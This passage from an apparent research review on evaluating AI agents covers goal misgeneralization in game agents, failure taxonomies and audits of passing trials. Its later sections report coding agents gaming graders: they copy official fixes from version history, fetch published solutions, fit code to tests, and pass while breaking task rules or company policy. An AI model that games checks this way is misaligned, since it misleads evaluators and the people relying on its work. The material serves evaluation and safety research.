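The share of exceptions in training needed to prevent a shortcut varies between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past it. Shah and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each level, after which their agents could find it anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built simpler versions of the cheese and key games and varied the share of training levels that separated the shortcut from the goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached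 about 10 percent. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

They show mathematically why a few exceptions may not be enough to prevent the shortcut. Let scores for each level run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels that separate the shortcut from the goal. An agent that follows the shortcut perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and gets the best possible score in all the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, it can stop at the shortcut whenever α ≤ ε. Whether it does depends on the network, the algorithm and chance.

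Training tends to remove a shortcut that fails often, because it loses the agent many points. The shortcuts most likely to remain in a well-trained agent are therefore the ones that rarely fail under training conditions, so failures collected under those conditions may reveal little about them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that targets these rare failures. A second program searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on those. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1 percent of levels were separating levels. The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score, and in the key game a poor estimate made one version do worse than ordinary training.

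The learned rule can also lie between the shortcut and the goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. Training trials lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In trials of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They collected more shields than agents trained on long trials, but fewer than a rule of always preferring shields would predict. Such an agent follows the shortcut to a degree, which a coder who marks each trial yes or no will partly miss.

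### Telling a wrong goal from loss of direction

Langosco and colleagues tested a formal way to distinguish an agent that heads for the wrong place from one that has no destination. They used a method that Orseau, one of the researchers, had helped develop in 2018, which compares two explanations of a path through a grid. The first is an "agent", which moves towards a destination with some random steps. The second is a "device", which has no destination and reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square, also with some random steps.

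Nobody knows in advance which destination or which set of reactions to consider, so the method averages over all of them:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | goal) × p(goal)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | reactions) × p(reactions)

The first sum runs over every possible destination and the second over every possible set of reactions. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path is goal-directed is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

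The researchers applied this to four types of path in a 20 by 20 grid. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Type of path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In-distribution: reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal: goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
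| Capability failure: loses direction from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the capability failure from everything else. The wrong-goal path is several million times more probable if the system is heading for a destination than if it is a device following a set of reactions (the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 16). The capability failure is slightly more probable as the output of a device.

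The method does not identify the goal from in-distribution trials, because when the goal is always on the same square, "go to the goal" and "go to that square" predict the same path and both count as goal-directed. The in-distribution and wrong-goal paths in this experiment came from the same policy. Once the goal moves, the path's destination becomes informative, and Bayes' rule can assign probabilities to the possible destinations. An evaluator could use the method to check whether a coder was right to write "lost direction", but not to find out why an ordinary delivery succeeded.

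The evidence for the method is also limited because the researchers generated the four types of path with programs they wrote, not with trained agents. The wrong-goal program always took the shortest route to the old location. The capability-failure program moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a memorised route, which it then followed to the end. Real paths are less tidy. The CoinRun agent at the wall, for example, travels with obvious direction and then repeats one movement until time runs out. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

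Without such a check, a fall in score is ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 modified tasks from 17 Atari games, including simplified versions of their training tasks. Every type of agent scored significantly lower over the full set, and the study concludes that current agents consistently learn shortcuts. That may be right, but the lower scores alone can't rule out that the changed screens confused the agents and left them acting aimlessly.

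### The yellow gem and the red line

In a second version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of trials (n = 102), not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour instead of shape.

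Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to explain this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The original agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because the gem was the only object it could see.

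Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also measured how often agents reached an object by accident. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object 80 percent of the time counted as a full preference. They used episode length to detect loss of direction, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving agent took about 96.

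The first 100 agents differed only in their random seeds, and most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line. The change should have made no difference if the agents had simply learned to look for yellow.

This happens because the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the training gives it no reason to prefer one. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green channel. An agent that relies on that channel will detect the yellow gem but not the red line, and will seem to follow colour more than shape.

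To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that chose the green line over the red line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The preference between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship and thought something else was also involved.

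The original trials were accurate, but they didn't test enough alternatives to support a claim about colour in general. "Prefers colour to shape" and "finds its target through the green channel" predict the same choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Only a test with a line of another colour could distinguish these explanations, and only retraining could show that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed.

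Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. They found the opposite preference, with shape generally having more influence than colour on which object the agents pursued. The difference may be partly because none of their colours was a mixture of two channels, as yellow is. They used one kind of network and one seed per agent, so their result does not establish a general preference for shape either.

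Brown and Young found that their agents chose quite consistently between unfamiliar objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back from the scoring. Behaviour outside the training conditions can thus be quite regular even when nothing in the training determined it.

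### What carries over to language-model agents

These experiments show that a trained agent can succeed through a shortcut and remain competent when the shortcut fails, but not how common this is. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples, which therefore provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice. A researcher who makes a cue and a goal coincide in every training level, and then tests the agent where they conflict, has chosen conditions that favour finding a shortcut.

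The game agents also learned from scratch, in one type of environment, with a small set of possible movements. A language-model agent first learns from a huge body of text, then usually goes through several stages of further training, and it receives instructions in words. An instruction such as "collect the coin, wherever it is" could rule out a shortcut that rewards alone would leave open. But there are many more places a shortcut could come from. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on two goals in sequence, and found that after the second stage the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. An evaluator who looks for cues only in a language model's latest training may miss a shortcut it learned earlier.

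Shah and colleagues give one example from a language model, although it involved a prompt instead of training. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" and, once told, answered 8. It had apparently learned from the examples to ask at least one question before answering. A grader that checked only the final answer would have passed this trial, so someone coding only the failed trials would never have seen the unnecessary question.

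Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied the planted-shortcut design to agents more like current ones, language models that learn through reinforcement learning when to use tools such as web search and code execution. They tested the agents on prompts that contained a superficial cue for a tool but did not require it. Unnecessary tool calls rose by up to 39 percent. The shortcut appeared only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably, so an agent that uses a tool well may still rely on a shortcut to decide when to use it. An agent can also search unnecessarily and still answer correctly, so an outcome label based only on the answer could miss the unnecessary search.

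Nobody planted the cues that language-model agents in ordinary use may rely on, so an evaluator has to guess which coincidences in the training data might matter before designing a diagnostic trial. Retraining is also a practical obstacle. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could retrain a maze agent in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, but they considered it infeasible to repeat the training of a frontier model with hundreds of different seeds. The evaluator usually has a single trained model and can vary only the tasks it is given.

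## Studies that classify only failed trials

Evaluators who cannot retrain a model can still study its failures, and several research groups have sorted hundreds or thousands of them into taxonomies (lists of defined categories). The groups differed in which failures they kept, what they counted as an error and how they turned labels into percentages. These choices affect which mechanism looks dominant.

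### How researchers build a failure taxonomy

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for agent failures that better surrounding software could prevent. They sampled 50 tasks at random from each of five benchmarks, which covered airline bookings, retail orders, a file system, customer management and medical records. They set aside 20 of each 50 for testing fixes and read 142 failed trials by three OpenAI models on the rest. They split each task into subtasks. To move a customer to a cheaper flight, for instance, an agent has to look up the customer, find the reservation, find the cheaper flight and change the booking. For each failed trial, they found the first subtask that went wrong and gave the failure one of six labels, such as failing to find necessary data or breaking a company rule. Failures to gather information made up 27 to 30 percent of each model's total.

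Song and colleagues did not count errors that the agent later corrected. This makes sense for people who want to fix what breaks, since a mistyped command that the agent retypes does little harm, but it makes the definition of an error depend on the trial's outcome. An agent might overlook the same reservation in two trials and notice in time in only one. The rule would then record a failure to find data only in the trial where the agent didn't notice. Under this rule every category has a frequency of zero among successes, so nobody can calculate a meaningful likelihood ratio from the labels.

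*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round. They chose six broad categories in advance. A language model summarised each failure and proposed three to eight short tags with supporting evidence. The researchers merged near-duplicate tags, grouped the tags into narrower categories, and looked for new categories in clusters of tags that didn't fit the existing ones. As a check, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4 percent of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels.

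The study concludes that problems of recovery and consensus dominate, rather than isolated first-round mistakes. However, it excluded wrong debates that ended after one round, which are the clearest examples of first-round mistakes. There were only 332 of them, so even if none involved failed recovery, the failed-recovery label would still apply to 86 percent of all wrong debates, compared with the reported 94.9 percent.

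The definition of a failed recovery is a bigger problem, because it would fit almost any failure in this sample, whatever caused it. A debate counts as one if an error, a disagreement or a chance to correct something came up and the group did not end up with the better-supported answer. Standard debates stopped as soon as the agents agreed, so a debate that went past the first round had usually involved some disagreement, and a wrong final answer means the group didn't resolve it correctly.

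*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating a robot that goes to the wrong place from one that goes nowhere. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or blurred information in coding and database tasks, and in some trials let agents ask a simulated person for it. A language model then sorted more than 3,600 failed trials. In "alignment" failures, the agent pursues the wrong objective or fabricates information. In "logic" failures, it reasons badly from correct premises. A further category, under tool use, covers agents that explore without taking the critical step, often until they use up their step budget.

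These boundaries can be hard to see in a record. When GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a redefined goal, but an agent that had simply misread the request might have left the same record. The classifying model's labels were stable when it was run again (a kappa of 0.928). The researchers also reviewed random subsets by hand and refined the definitions until they found no more systematic disagreements.

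*UniACE* mixes two kinds of category. Three of its six categories describe how a trial ended, with the agent running out of steps, time or room for more text. The other three describe a supposed fault, such as "reasoning deficit", which is the most common label for three of the four models. Running out of steps accounts for 32.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's labels. But the agents had at most 20 steps, and an agent that wasted them through poor reasoning could fit either kind of category.

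### What the percentages are percentages of

*UniACE* reports shares as fractions of labels, while Pitre and colleagues mainly report the fraction of failed debates that carry a label. They also give the number of labels in each category, so readers can calculate both percentages from the same coding.

| Category | Failed debates with the label | Share of 3,211 debates | Share of 15,087 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
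| Recovery | 3,046 | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus | 2,677 | 83.4% | 27.5% |
| Coordination | 1,702 | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Tools and evidence | 1,430 | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning | 1,390 | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | 456 | 14.2% | 3.2% |

Failed recovery appears in nearly all the debates and accounts for a third of the labels. Tool and evidence errors appear in more debates than reasoning errors do but account for fewer labels, because reasoning errors tended to occur more times in each debate that had them.

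Trinh and colleagues calculate shares within each dimension of failure, which can mislead a reader who remembers only the percentage. On database tasks where GPT-5.4 could not ask for help, it redefined the goal from the outset in 11 of the 15 traces classed as alignment failures (73.3 percent). But the researchers also list 99 logic failures and 14 tool-use failures for this model under the same conditions, so redefined goals make up about 9 percent of all 128 entries. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that the model usually pursues the wrong objective, even when it fails.

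### When new failures stop producing new categories

Researchers often treat a category list as complete once further failures add no new categories, a point they call saturation. Pitre and colleagues tested for saturation by drawing random samples from their failed debates and counting how many categories of the finished taxonomy appeared in each sample. Samples of 50 contained all the categories at the two broadest levels and 80.8 percent of the most detailed labels. The share of detailed labels rose to 95.4 percent in samples of 500 and 99.2 percent in samples of 2,000.

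If a category occurs in a share *p* of failures, the probability that it appears at least once among *n* randomly chosen failures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The rarest broad category, communication, occurs in 14.2 percent of the failed debates. A sample of 50 has a 99.95 percent chance of including it, so quick saturation of the broad categories was almost certain. One detailed label, for misreading a tool's output, occurs in only 14 of the 3,211 debates. A sample of 50 has about a 20 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 500 has about an 89 percent chance.

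The *p* in this formula is a frequency among failures. If a mechanism operates only in successes, *p* is zero, and the probability of finding it stays zero however large *n* is. An evaluator could read 50,000 of the door-following robot's failures from buildings where every shelf stands beside a blue door, and the list would still not include door-following. Saturation is good evidence that the list covers the kinds of failure these tasks produce, but it is not evidence about successes.

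A list of failure codes that is complete for one kind of work may not suit another. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, used the same automated procedure to build taxonomies for six domains. On average, two of these taxonomies shared only 14 percent of their combined codes.

### Which rule comes first

Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, tested the belief that small models fail at database work because they can't reason well enough. They ran 39 open models on a laptop, plus one commercial model, in a database program to whose code they contribute. They sorted 2,100 failed runs into four classes:

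- "clock", if the run hit a time or turn limit;
- "capability", if the model used no tool at all;
- "verification", if it filed a report that the server rejected;
- "transport", if it used tools within the limits but never managed to deliver a result.

The rule for "capability" checks only whether the model used a tool, although the label suggests a mechanism. A run that used no tool before its time ran out also fits "clock", so its label depends on which rule the researchers apply first.

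| Class | Clock rule first | Capability rule first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transport | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Clock | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| Verification | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Capability | 17.3% | 24.3% |

Capability is the smallest class in one column and the second largest in the other, although both columns classify the same runs. Bozoğlan and colleagues preferred to apply the clock rule first because nearly all the runs that fitted both rules had produced no text. They suspected that the laptop was short of memory, since one model had taken up 51 of its 64 gigabytes. This guess is reasonable, but they made it before counting, and it affected the count. They also report that 231 runs fitted both rules, but only 147 change class in their table. If all 231 had changed, capability would have reached 28.3 percent.

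Their claim that most of these failures came from runs that had used a tool is more robust. It does not depend on the order of the rules, and it held in 99.7 percent of the datasets they simulated by resampling whole models. The full ranking, with transport largest and capability smallest, held in only 74.5 percent of them.

A different coding rule can reverse the diagnosis. Bozoğlan and colleagues discuss another study, ToolFailBench, in which models failed to call a tool much more often than they misused the result. When a model writes out a tool call as ordinary text and the software doesn't execute it, ToolFailBench counts this as calling no tool, while Bozoğlan and colleagues count it as a transport failure.

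### Failures that the agent did not cause

Some trials fail because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems on which automated tests decide whether an agent's solution passes. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the full set if all the others are sound. But someone who classifies failures will draw heavily on the problems that models often fail, which is where OpenAI found the flaws.

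These false failures matter more as an agent improves. Suppose an agent solves 900 of 1,000 problems and faulty tests reject 5 percent of its correct solutions. It then has 100 real failures and 45 false ones, so 31 percent of its failures are false. If a later version solves 980 problems, it has 20 real failures and 49 false ones, so 71 percent are false. A coder who assumes that every failed trial contains a decisive mistake will probably find one in the false failures too, since even successful trials often contain errors.

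The software around an agent can also cause failures. Bozoğlan and colleagues found that their server required a field in one tool, forbade it in the related tool that prepared the report, and then failed the run because the field was missing. In 27 of the 69 final turns whose text they examined, the model had written a complete tool call as plain text, which the server did not execute.

*UniACE* gives a similar example from the web, where some reference pages had disappeared or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers replaced live pages with saved copies, scores rose in all four comparisons, in one case from 30.6 to 68.3 percent. They caution that the saved copies also changed what material was available and how it was presented, so inaccessible pages may not explain the whole difference.

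### What failures can establish without successes

One clear failure can prove that a mechanism exists. Trinh and colleagues describe a trial in which the task's documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database. GPT-5.4 still matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and ran its query. The trial shows that this agent sometimes relies on data that its instructions rule out, and no number of successful trials could overturn that, but it does not show how often this happens.

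Failures are also a good place to look for diagnostic trials that arise in ordinary use, because a shortcut usually fails when its cue is separated from the goal. In the earlier example of 10,000 deliveries, parcels left at a displaced door make up 27.5 percent of the door-following robot's failures but only 1.9 percent of its deliveries, so an evaluator who reads failures will find them about 14 times as often as one who reads deliveries at random. However, if a robot sometimes ignores the displaced door and finds the shelf, those trials are successes, and an evaluator who reads only failures will overestimate how often it follows the door when the door is away from the shelf.

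Tasks can be designed to make failures more informative. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if models almost never passed it without asking for help, and if at least one model passed nearly all such tasks when given the missing information. Guessing and asking therefore lead to different outcomes, whereas on ordinary benchmarks they often lead to the same one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 86 percent of the database tasks with full information but only 5.3 percent when it had to decide for itself what to ask, and its questions resolved 14 percent of the gaps. The data on questions matter because an agent can also ask the right question and then fail through some other mistake.

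The case for using failures to guide repairs is strong. Song and colleagues changed the agents' software environment to address the failures they had found, then tested the changes on the tasks they had set aside. Success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percent on average, with no change to the models. Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to their server, which raised six models' scores by 6 to 21 points out of 30. Such tests support the causal claim that the repair reduces the number of failed trials.

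Studies that classify only failed trials provide much weaker support for claims about how the agent works. Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent a list of failure codes to check its work against, and it solved 70 percent of a small version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60 percent when it criticised its own work in free text. But the agent also solved 68 percent with MAST, an older list of fourteen failure modes that several of the same researchers had compiled from other agents' trials. Evidently, a list can help an agent even if it isn't based on that agent's behaviour.

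A failed trial can also serve as its own control. Epidemiologists call this the case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991. To study whether exertion triggers heart attacks, a researcher compares what each patient was doing just before the attack with what the same patient was doing earlier. Lasting differences between patients do not affect the comparison, because each patient is compared only with themselves.

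The annotations by Zhao and colleagues would suit such a comparison, since they mark the step at which each failed command-line trial went decisively wrong. Suppose an evaluator takes 300 of these trials and checks whether the agent received an error message just before the decisive step and just before one earlier step. In 90 trials a message came only before the decisive step, and in 30 only before the earlier one. The other 180 trials, where both steps match, don't affect the estimate. The ratio of 90 to 30 suggests that an error message triples the odds of a decisive mistake at that step. The task and the model can't explain the difference, because they are the same at both steps.

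The position of the step might explain it, though. Agents tend to explore first and make changes later, so anything common late in a trial will seem to trigger mistakes. Half of the trials had gone wrong by step 7, which leaves few earlier steps for comparison. The evaluator must use the decisive step, not the first visible sign of trouble. That sign typically came around step 16, when the agent may already have been dealing with the consequences of its mistake.

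The design can support a claim about what triggers an error only if the trigger is present at some steps of a trial and absent at others. A robot that follows the blue door does so at every step, so its earlier steps can't serve as a comparison.

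## Studies that inspect successful trials

Several research groups have started reading the successful trials that failure coding excludes. They report lucky passes, unearned passes and corrupt successes, which are different problems despite their similar names.

The delivery robot could pass a trial in three flawed ways. It might wander round the lobby, bump into the shelf and leave the parcel there, which is a poor process that happened to work. It might hold the parcel up to the shelf's scanner and drive away with it, which exploits the grader if the grader checks only for a scan. Or it might deliver the parcel properly after cutting through a ward that its instructions put off limits, which breaks a rule. Only in the scanner case is the parcel not left on the shelf.

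### Passes reached by a poor process

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) graded how coding agents reach passing solutions. They collected 2,614 trials of one agent program, OpenHands, running with eight language models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Grading a trial required examples of successful work on the same task, so they kept only the 47 tasks with at least five passing trials. That left 1,815 trials, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

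For each task, the researchers merged passing trials into a reference tree. Trials that begin with equivalent steps share a trunk, which branches where the agents took different approaches, so each path through the tree is a solution that passed. When grading a trial, the researchers left it out of the reference. A rule-based program labeled each step as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change or bookkeeping. Its labels matched the consensus of five software engineers and two language models on 93.8 percent of 192 steps.

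The quality score is a weighted sum of six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × sequence + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of the closest reference path that the trial matched, and alignment measures whether it matched those steps in roughly the right order. Stages is the share of the kinds of activity in the reference that also appear in the trial, and sequence measures how similar their order is in both. Coherence rewards progress from exploring to changing to checking, and penalises backtracking and blind retries. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

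Sahoo and colleagues call a pass "Lucky" if it scores below 47, "Ideal" if it scores 70 or more, and "Solid" in between. By this standard, 122 passes (10.7 percent) were Lucky, 785 were Solid and 229 were Ideal. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5 percent of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 (1 of 196) to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1 (26 of 112).

The study shows convincingly that agents pass in different ways. The figure of 10.7 percent is less reliable, because it depends on the cutoff. In a pilot set of 278 trials, the researchers found that a cutoff of 46.4 best separated passes from failures, but this was on a different score, which weights its parts differently and leaves out the outcome. They then rounded the cutoff up to 47 and applied it to the quality score. This gives no reason to think that 47 separates skilled passes from lucky ones.

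Building the reference from passes also causes a problem. Coverage, stages, sequence and alignment make up 65 percent of the score, and all four are higher when a trial resembles earlier passes, so an agent with a sound but unusual solution loses points. Sahoo and colleagues classed 15 of the 122 Lucky passes as "Divergent-but-Valid", and without those the rate of Lucky passes is 9.4 percent. When they rebuilt each reference from five passes, none by the model under test, the rate was 8.3 percent. Some references may also contain poor work, since 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one Lucky pass among the trials available for merging. Excluding Lucky passes from the rebuilt references raised the rate from 8.3 to 9.2 percent.

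These corrections are small, but they don't deal with a shortcut that most passing trials share. The shortcut would become part of the reference and raise the score of every trial that used it. If the delivery robot's reference were built from its passes in ordinary buildings, it would consist of smooth drives to the blue door. The door-follower's deliveries would then score well, while a robot that stopped to read the signs would look erratic.

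A low score doesn't imply a shortcut either. In the 42 trials that make up the largest group of Lucky passes, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. It may still have been pursuing the intended goal, though inefficiently. The 41 trials in which the agent made a partial repair and the tests didn't cover the rest are more relevant to this subject.

The Lucky passes fit even the label "disorderly" only loosely. The study lists regression cycles first among their characteristics, yet it found regression loops in 18 percent of Lucky passes and 47.6 percent of Ideal ones. It attributes the many loops in Ideal trials to length, since those agents explored more. Blind retries were also slightly less common in Lucky passes, but each one wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in Ideal passes.

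Some Lucky passes may reveal more about the tests than about the agent. According to the case study, on one task GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the source file, and GPT-4.1 read and searched for 34 steps without making an edit. Both trials passed, so if the records are complete, the tests accepted unrepaired code. Faulty tests can evidently accept bad work as well as reject correct work.

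The differences between models are better supported than the overall rate. On the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, the Lucky share still ranged from 0 to 21.4 percent across models, and their ranking by quality score did not change. Easier tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why some models had so few Lucky passes.

### Passes that exploit the grader

An agent that copies the answer can still follow an orderly process, so checking only whether the process is orderly may miss such passes. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited only passing trials, 3,810 in total from five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect a real solution to the task. They count it as a violation only if the record shows a concrete way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link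 between it and the grade.

The distinction between unearned passes and confirmed violations matters because a weak grader can pass bad work without any exploit. In one unearned pass, the agent wrote the requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and the grader accepted them. In a confirmed violation, an agent fetched the published version of the file it was supposed to write and reproduced its contents.

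Any pass on a task that researchers have made impossible reveals an exploit, but on ordinary tasks a judge has to infer one from the record. Luo and colleagues used one language model as the judge, a second to challenge its verdict, and a third to settle disagreements. To check this process, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trials as legitimate, unearned or violations. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of those. This supports the automated verdicts in clear cases, but the eight trials on which the researchers disagreed were presumably the hard ones.

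Violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, varied sharply between models. Luo and colleagues counted a task as a violation if any passing trial on it was a violation, so the rates are shares of tasks, not trials.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
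| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Much of the rise and fall came from agents reading the official fix in the project's version history. It is hard to establish from passes alone that the newest models have stopped cheating, because a model that gives up an exploit often fails the task instead, and the task then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67 percent, so this selection explains only a small part of the fall to 11 percent.

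The test conditions may explain more of the drop, since a model can hardly copy a fix that its test environment has removed. Luo and colleagues took the trials as they found them and did not equalise access to the internet or to version histories, so they do not attribute the drop to better alignment.

An audit published in 2025 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found far fewer such passes. CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its own earlier evaluations and had people verify each successful case. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five by fitting its code to the tests without properly fixing the problem, and o3 had passed two after looking up a newer version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, three passes by GPT-5 and one by o3 relied on solutions published online. These low counts do not contradict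 the high rates on SWE-Bench Pro, because the audit covered older models on different tasks and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

Rare exploits are easy to overlook. An evaluator who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 trials at random would have only a 41 percent chance of finding any of the five. CAISI recommends automated tools for reviewing records because spot checks may not be enough.

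### Three time horizons from one set of trials

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that how an evaluator treats exploit passes can affect a measurement more than anything else. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the horizon from how consistently the model completes them.

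METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Counting the cheating trials as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

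How an evaluator labels cheating trials can change a model's measured time horizon, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It passes three honestly, passes four by cheating, and fails three. If the evaluator counts the cheating trials as failures, the pass rate is 3 out of 10, and the time horizon, the task length at which the pass rate falls to half, is below 16 hours. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the horizon is above 16 hours. The effect is largest when the model cheats mostly on long tasks, because the results on those tasks determine the horizon.

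Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting the trials as failures assumes that it would never have passed honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it always would have, at least if the result is meant to describe its ability to do the work. Discarding them assumes that the model would have passed those trials as often as the ones in which it didn't cheat, which is too generous if it uses exploits when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide confidence interval.

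When an agent passes by cheating, the pass doesn't show whether it could have succeeded legitimately. Luo and colleagues closed the exploits in a few tasks and reran them. On a software repair task where an agent had copied the official fix, new trials produced legitimate passes. On a task that required reconstructing a robot's design, three models had passed by retrieving a published description. Without internet access, Fable 5 passed one of its three new trials, and the other models failed all of theirs.

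METR interpreted its result using two other pieces of evidence: benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Passes that break the rules

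A customer-service agent can leave the records in the right state and still mislead the customer or ignore company policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with airline bookings or retail orders and has to follow written policies. Each model attempted every task four times.

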